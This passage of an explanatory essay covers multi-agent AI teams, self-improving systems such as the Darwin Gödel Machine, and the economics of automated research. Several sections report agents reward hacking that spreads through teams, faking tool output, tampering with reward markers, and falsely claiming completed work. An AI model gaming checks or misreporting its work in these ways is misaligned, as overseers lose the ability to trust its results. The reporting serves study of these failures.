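| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

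Adding agents changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all team designs and benchmarks, but the effect depended almost entirely on the task. Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about its regulators and a third looks at its operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. To craft a wall in the Minecraft task, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts it. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The team spent much of its limited computation on messages.

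Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so a single agent has probably passed that level on many more tasks, although employers can also give newer models harder work. The tests also set a fixed limit on computation, so a company that gave each added agent its own budget might see larger gains, at a higher cost.

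Coordination was expensive. A single agent needed 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, a team with a coordinator 27.7, and the design that added direct discussion 44.3. For each success, the coordinated team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and the combined design five times as many. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n with the formula

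$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

By this formula, doubling a team from five agents to ten roughly triples the turns needed, from about 51 to about 157. The formula was fitted to averages across quite different designs with few agents, so it is a weak guide to teams of hundreds. In separate tests with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro with fewer.

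Kim and colleagues built some web-research teams from a strong and a weak model of the same family. In all three families tested, coordinated teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This result doesn't support Patel's expectation that the chief executive's role would justify the most computation, though strategic decisions may well differ from assigning web searches.

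Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested larger teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to the book in which Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project can make it later. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running the same Kimi model, built web applications such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose as they grew further.

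A company pays for the total, which kept rising as the team grew, so eight is not necessarily the ideal size. A larger team would have to justify its higher cost by building the application faster or better. One difficulty is that a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and 496 for 32. If all messages go through one coordinator, 32 agents need only 31 links. When Wu and colleagues organised agents this way, quality and token use were similar to other team designs, but the work took longer.

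Models have also done poorly in other tests of teamwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models programming together did worse than one alone. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News cites a finding that teams of language models perform 8% to 38% worse than their best member, because they average the views of experts and non-experts instead of deferring to the expert. A team whose best member could solve 70 out of 100 problems alone would solve 43 to 64. Copies of one model start with equal ability, but they could make the same mistake when only one of them has read the decisive document.

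### Errors that copies share

Teams can also improve quality by checking one another's work, but copies are poorly suited to this because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a program. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the reviewers are identical and always miss the same faults, they miss 10% together, and the second review adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer misses a fault with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is

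$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults together miss 5.5%.

Adding more copies to check for faults may not help much. Suppose a model can never detect 5% of faults, and each copy misses another 5% by chance. Two copies together would miss about 5.3% of faults, and a hundred would still miss 5%. The copies' shared training can cause these blind spots. So can a misleading document or badly worded instruction that every copy reads, even when the model itself is sound.

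Kim and colleagues found that the average similarity between team members' outputs ranged from 0.41 to 0.50, where 1 means identical in meaning. This doesn't measure how correlated their errors were, since two agents can describe the same mistake in different words. Teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams without any checking made 4.6% more. Review by a similar agent therefore caught some errors, but far fewer than the first calculation would suggest for an independent reviewer who misses only 10%. Poor checking, rather than shared blind spots, may explain some of that shortfall.

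### Cheating that spreads

Copies respond to the same things in the same way, so whatever leads one astray can do the same to most of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

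Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment with other models, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%.

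By contrast, all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test when they could see a cheat that had been accepted. Honest and dishonest agents are equally easy to copy, so a team's reliability depends heavily on which model it runs.

Some agents needed little encouragement to start cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, even though the same instructions prohibited it. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. Agents also copied earlier cheats less often when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, with the rate falling from 96% to 68%.

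Rejecting cheats only partly prevented later cheating. In one experiment, a reviewer running GPT-5.6 Luna approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The workers ran the same model as the reviewer, so the model could recognise the cheat when asked to judge the code but often used it when asked to pass the test. The workers may have learned a working method from the rejected code.

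Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it had been accepted.

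These experiments probably exaggerate how often cheating would spread in ordinary work, because honest code could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one. A fresh instance that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%. A company can therefore remove much of a bad influence by starting a new instance, which it can't do with a human employee.

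### Problems left to someone else

Teams can also produce bad results even when no member breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and nine-agent teams to build the same software. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager who divided the work into eight parts. In the first task, the software had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000.

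Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so no software could catch that many cases and stay within the budget. The builders had to choose between missing cases and exceeding the budget, and teams generally left more cases untreated than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

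Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Using another model to read the agents' transcripts, they found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was harming patients, or try to repair it once they noticed. Single agents had an average advantage of 24 points across the models, but this fell to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviours.

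Each programmer was doing the part it had been given, not pursuing a private interest as Olson's free riders do, and employers usually want agents to stay within their assignments. In the second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference in that task. A test of one team is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team with a different job.

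Many obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, the document alone by 15, and the two together by 32. In a separate test in which agents wrote consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethical conduct score of teams running Opus 4.1 above the single agent's. All the models in these tests were Anthropic's.

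### Restoring some independence

The safety lead had the same weights as the other programmers, so changing a copy's role can make it notice things that its colleagues overlook. Vaid's reviewer also caught almost every cheat because it had a different job from the workers. Roles seem to help most when the problem comes from an agent's incentives or narrow assignment, but they can't help with a fault the model can't recognise in any role.

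Using a different model for the second review could help with such faults. If two copies each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. Replacing the second copy with a weaker reviewer that misses 30% of faults, but whose errors are independent, would lower that to 3%. On these figures, any independent reviewer that misses fewer than 55% of faults would be a better second reviewer than another copy. However, different companies' models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

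The evidence on mixed teams is weak so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 combinations of models on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. In these tests, the weaker model did part of the work. A company could instead have its best model do the work and use another model only to check it, which would keep more of the quality and still make the checking somewhat independent.

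Another option is better automatic checks. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't write code just to fit the tests. But according to Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News, when the researcher McEntire added safeguards against dysfunction to groups of agents, the groups produced more of it, including rejections with no factual basis and checks that only looked thorough. Hidden tests are less prone to this because they run the code instead of relying on an agent's judgement. However, a copy of the model that wrote the code may also write the tests, and if it misunderstood the task in the same way, the faulty code will pass.

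## How AI systems modify themselves and build successors

I. J. Good expected AI to make better AI. How quickly it can do so depends on what it changes. A current AI system could change its instructions and scaffolding, its weights, the methods for training the next model, or the chips AI runs on.

### What a system can change

Instructions and scaffolding are the easiest parts of an AI system to change, because they are ordinary text and code. An agent can rewrite an instruction file in seconds and start using the new version immediately. Finding out whether the new version is better takes longer. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own scaffolding, and estimates that testing one version on 60 programming tasks cost about $350.

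Changing a model's weights requires further training. Cursor retrains and tests its programming model in about five hours. New training can overwrite old skills, so developers also have to test the skills they didn't mean to change.

A new training method, such as a better rule for adjusting the weights, has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Researchers can test it on a tiny model in minutes, for the price of renting one chip. But only a full training run, which takes weeks or months and costs far more, shows for certain whether it works on a large model.

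Chips take the longest to improve. A new generation usually takes years to design and manufacture. Engineers can simulate a new circuit and check with software that it gives the right results, but nobody can run a large model on it until a factory has made it.

An agent that edits its scaffolding improves itself in a fairly literal sense. The same weights go on working with better tools, and the agent can use those tools for its next edit. A model that helps to train its successor gains nothing itself. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Sol's own weights stayed as they were. (OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention this help.)

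Company statements can blur the difference between a model modifying itself and building its successor. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". A model can't help before it exists, so any such help must have come from earlier versions. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that current models also already improve the next generation less directly, by producing or selecting its training data.

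### Proof and trial

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program contains a formal description of its code, its hardware and its goal, which is to maximise some quantity U, such as the total reward it will collect. It searches for proofs alongside its ordinary work, and makes a rewrite as soon as it can prove that

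$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep the present code and go on searching}]$$

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side takes into account any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting, and not just better than the present code. If the machine's description of itself and the world is correct, it will never accept a small improvement that costs it a larger one.

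Nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs for a modern AI system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the agent's task and how its underlying model was trained, and a testing tool that helps in one setup may hinder the agent in another. No known theory lets anyone deduce from the code whether a tool will help.

Current systems make a variant, test it and keep it if it scores well. Sotala envisioned this kind of search, in which a digital mind would test each altered copy of itself over a long period. Testing can be used when proof is impractical, but it can miss harm that appears only later or in situations the tests don't cover. Proof is still useful for narrow changes, such as replacing a circuit with a smaller one that must give exactly the same outputs.

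### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests and borrowed the rest of their method from evolution. Their system starts with one coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose weights stay fixed throughout. The agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view, create or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats these steps 80 times:

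1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt another 140.
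5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The rule stops the system from spending all its effort on one family. This turned out to matter, because the line that led to the best agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents.

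On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python programs, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent with results checked by the benchmark's organisers solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

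Most of the successful changes were ordinary engineering. The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. One change made the agent check that it had altered something other than the tests, and try again if it hadn't. Another had it make several attempts and use a model to choose the best. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task.

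Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or altered. The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of the benchmark's tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

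The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the original agent made every edit, and by another 11 when improved agents did the editing. Only those 11 points count as recursive self-improvement, and they may overstate its effect, since the system with improved editors cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor.

People had also fixed much of the loop in advance, including the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Later systems have changed some of this. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a possible parent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because an agent that is good at programming tasks isn't necessarily good at producing better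 agents.

### Searches over algorithms and training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve other programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions serve as starting points for more changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

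AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. Google checked that the simpler circuit still worked correctly, then included it in the design of a forthcoming AI chip. Both results help build later models, but AlphaEvolve benefits only when it runs on those models or chips.

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that runs on one graphics chip. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if one test score improves. At that rate, 700 trials take about 58 hours. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent kept about 20 of 700 changes. Together these changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

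Agents have since beaten people at several tasks of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents from the company Prime Intellect that beat its human baseline at training a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, and agents that outdid researchers at using weak models to train stronger ones. The company Weco built a system that improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter.

Newer models can succeed where older ones got stuck. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up a program that trains an image classifier to 94% accuracy in 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it and had to start from a slower program. Claude Fable 5 did best, but according to the title, it was also "sota" (state of the art) at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

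Changing the scaffolding and the weights together can achieve more than changing either alone. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes SIA, a system in which one agent reads the record of each attempt and decides whether to rewrite the scaffolding or train the weights. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, the score stalled at 50% when only the scaffolding was changed, and rose to 70% when the weights were trained as well.

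### Shadow evaluations

All these searches had an automatic score to improve. Researchers often have no such score and must decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to test this kind of work. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results as they would a conference submission.

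One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble a tabular model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, and internet access. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept" beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

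The agents did all the engineering, though most of the collaborators had expected them to fail at it. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas, and one agent found a minor result about harmful training data that interested the researchers.

The agents did poorly when their ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after tests on small or artificial datasets, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

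Feedback from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their summary for general readers, the researchers spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. They still disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

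Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. To check whether the result depended on one model and its scaffolding, they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's programming tool. That model found better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also made no original contribution.

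A more basic objection is that AI progress may not need much open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress comes from open-ended work and how much from improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well.

### Tests of newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't use Fable 5 in the first round because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

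*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of even newer models. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions for success. The follow-ups were mainly in natural science, with some in machine learning. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit, and none of the resulting 135 papers met every condition.

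That standard is severe, since a paper with 20 conditions and a 95% chance of meeting each would meet all of them only 36% of the time. Progress is clear on less strict measures. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 84% of the requirements specific to each project, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations. It met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success on 4 of the 15 projects, while Opus 4.8 did so on none. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work.

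The newer models also made fewer false claims of completed work. Lee and colleagues found such claims in 9 of Opus 4.8's 15 papers, 2 of Claude Opus 5.5's and 1 of GPT-6 Astra's. But some weaknesses seen in the shadow evaluations recurred. In 58 of the 64 runs that the researchers inspected, agents accepted their own checks too easily, and in 34 they noticed an unmet requirement and carried on without fixing it. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to confirm that all 41 experiments were complete.

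Agents that choose their own questions seem to do sound but unexciting work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five papers by such agents average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Neither reviewer clearly recommended any of the papers for a conference's main programme.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report more encouraging results in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no ideas and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents produced drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they expect a full review to take months. They also argue that a failure is evidence only about the model tested, on the date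 of the test. The progress from Opus 4.8 to GPT-6 Astra supports this, though both models still fell short of what the scientists wanted.

### A compact theory or a collection of tricks

Sotala asks whether intelligence has a compact theory, and the answer matters a great deal for self-improvement. A system that discovered such a theory might redesign itself in a few large steps. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate tricks, each new trick would help only a little, and perhaps in only one field.

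Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the growth in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Karpathy's experiment fits this pattern, since its 20 changes together saved 11%, an average of about 0.6% each.

Small tricks can still add up to fast progress if machines find them quickly. About 190 changes of that size would cut training time to a third, which is a year's progress in algorithms at the rate that Genewein and colleagues assume. At Karpathy's success rate, finding them would take 6,600 trials, or 23 days on a single chip. The real number of trials would be much higher, because the easiest improvements come first and many that help a tiny model won't help a large one. But a company can run thousands of them at once.

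Some improvements make it easier to find others. Sotala observed that a better module for designing modules would have a disproportionate effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved editing tools are a modest example, because its agents used them to edit their own code. The agents could read that code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way.

### Improving the score without improving the system

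A loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep variants that were just lucky. If 80 agents each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks, the best of them will score about 55% by luck alone. With 200 tasks each, the best would score about 48%. Longer tests therefore reduce the problem, but they cost more.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows signs of overfitting to the tasks that guided its search. Its score rose by 24 points on the Polyglot sample used in the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both, so the smaller gain wasn't simply due to harder tasks. Still, about two-thirds of the gain carried over to the full benchmark, and the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, which that run hadn't used.

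Agents can also raise a score by cheating. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that had to build a program to solve a set of problems. It built one that deliberately failed so that the error messages would contain the answers. In another benchmark, agents were supposed to train a small model but downloaded one that someone else had trained. The same source reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked the output of its tools and tampered with the markers that its reward depended on.

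Sotala discusses a similar danger called wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals. It may then no longer want to repair the fault. The usual defence is to keep the tests where the system can't alter them and to use new tasks for the final check. This works well for programs but is harder for research, where nobody has a reliable test for good ideas.

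### Gains that don't carry over

Developers replace their models often, so an improvement to the scaffolding is worth much more if it also helps the next model. The evidence that it does is mixed. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed for SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked even better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the agent it developed for Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the gains carry over, though the second gain is very small.

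Some later scaffolding has transferred better to other models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that improvements found with a model of 4 billion weights also helped 17 other models. They mostly fixed faults in tool use that many models share, such as badly formed commands. In tests of another system, scaffolding changes helped weak models most, apparently because strong ones could already work around the problems. Repeated rounds of such changes may therefore help less as the underlying models improve.

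A method that works on a benchmark can also fail in a real product. The same source describes an Anthropic project in which automated researchers closed most of the gap on a benchmark, but their method didn't work when Anthropic tried it in production.

### The length of a training run

If a full training run takes 100 days, a company that does one run at a time can produce fewer than four generations of models a year, even if AI designs each one instantly. Agents that edit their own scaffolding don't face this delay, but their weights still limit how much they can improve.

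Developers can avoid some of the delay by testing new methods on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, have predicted results very well over limited ranges, though some have broken down. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training.

Better methods could also shorten the full run. A threefold gain in efficiency would let a company train the same model in 33 days instead of 100. So far, developers have mostly wanted larger models. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, even as algorithms became more efficient, so a company that chose shorter runs would give up some of that growth.

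## How faster and more numerous workers affect output

In research, a hundred copies of a digital agent usually achieve less than one copy that works a hundred times as fast. Neither is likely to make a company or a country a hundred times as productive, because production also needs inputs that the agents don't supply. Economists describe both effects with simple formulas. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to an economy that doubles every 18 months, and much of the difference comes from the values people put into these formulas.

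### The parallel penalty

When a team doubles in size, its output usually less than doubles. Researchers express this loss, the parallel penalty, as an exponent λ (lambda) on the number of workers:

$$R = s \times N^{\lambda}$$

Research effort can be modelled as R = s × N^λ, where s is the workers' speed, N is their number, and λ determines how much each added worker's contribution shrinks as the workforce grows. If λ is 1, it doesn't shrink, so doubling the number of workers raises effort as much as doubling their speed. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many workers produce only 10 times the effort, while workers who are 100 times faster produce 100 times the effort. A company would then need 10,000 times as many workers to match a 100-fold gain in speed.

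The accounting formula W = N × s × h × q has no such exponent, so it suits work that can be split into independent tasks, such as answering customers' emails, where a second agent can answer as many as the first. Research is hard to split up because many steps depend on earlier results and people working separately often make the same discoveries. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies, suggests that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Copies of one model seem especially prone to this, since they tend to start from the same ideas.

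Dean's forecast includes a million copies working at 50 times human speed. Because of the penalty, with λ at 0.5, it would take 2.5 billion people working at normal speed to produce the same research effort, not the 50 million that multiplying copies by speed suggests. A headcount therefore undervalues fast copies, provided that their experiments can keep up. Otherwise, Amdahl's law limits the gain.

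### How well anyone knows lambda

Most estimates of λ come from the history of human research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the usual method, which starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. I is the research input, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and θ is a constant. To estimate β and λ, researchers choose one data series for the input, such as spending or the number of scientists, and another for technology, such as patents or productivity, then find the values that fit best.

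Choosing which data series to use is harder than fitting them. For chess programs, the input could be the few people who work on the best engines or everyone who writes game-playing software, and the smaller group can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing. A count of people also leaves out the computers they use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of input fits the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that extra research effort has no effect.

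Published values vary accordingly. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies with estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. Multiplying the number of researchers by 100 would multiply research effort by 1.6 at the low end of that range and by 50 at the high end.

A hundredfold increase is also far outside normal experience, and λ may fall as a team grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers a workforce of 800, then 4,000, then 200,000. Its assumptions roughly correspond to a λ of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second. On those guesses, each step raises effort only about threefold, even though the first multiplies the staff by five and the second by fifty.

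Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the ability to use many researchers at once is a kind of technology that has to improve as their number grows. This makes it implausible, according to the paper, that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, as forecasters usually assume. The technology would presumably include better ways of dividing up problems and merging results. If it keeps pace with the supply of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags somewhat, progress still explodes, but more slowly, and if it lags badly, growth may rise to a higher rate without continuing to accelerate. The teams of agents that Kim and colleagues tested did no better on average than single agents, which suggests that digital agents don't yet have much of this technology.

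### When one input grows and the other doesn't

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce needs equipment, materials and customers. Economists often describe how inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs of equal weight, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Y is output and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Chefs and ovens have a low σ, because extra chefs are little use without ovens. Gas and electric heating have a high one. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of X<sub>1</sub> × X<sub>2</sub>.

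Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and only the first one grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input grows 100-fold | Output when that input is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the gain comes early. Doubling the first input raises output by a third, and multiplying it by a further 50 raises output by less than half. A company with a low σ therefore gains a lot from its first digital agents but very little from its millionth, unless it also expands the other inputs they work with.

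Few people know the value of σ for their own business, and economists also have trouble measuring it. In AI research, the two inputs would be the researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Whitfill and Wu's inconclusive attempt to estimate how well one can replace the other.

### Weak links

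Jones thinks σ is well below 1 for the economy as a whole. He calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". For example, the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because a few rubber seals had stiffened in the cold, and better engines or computers could not have made up for them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

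The argument goes back to a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They warned that Baumol's cost disease could limit AI's effect on growth. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the goods that remain hard to produce, and growth comes to depend on those goods. Jones (2025) writes that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

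Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They ask what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now make up a share c of GDP, then GDP grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

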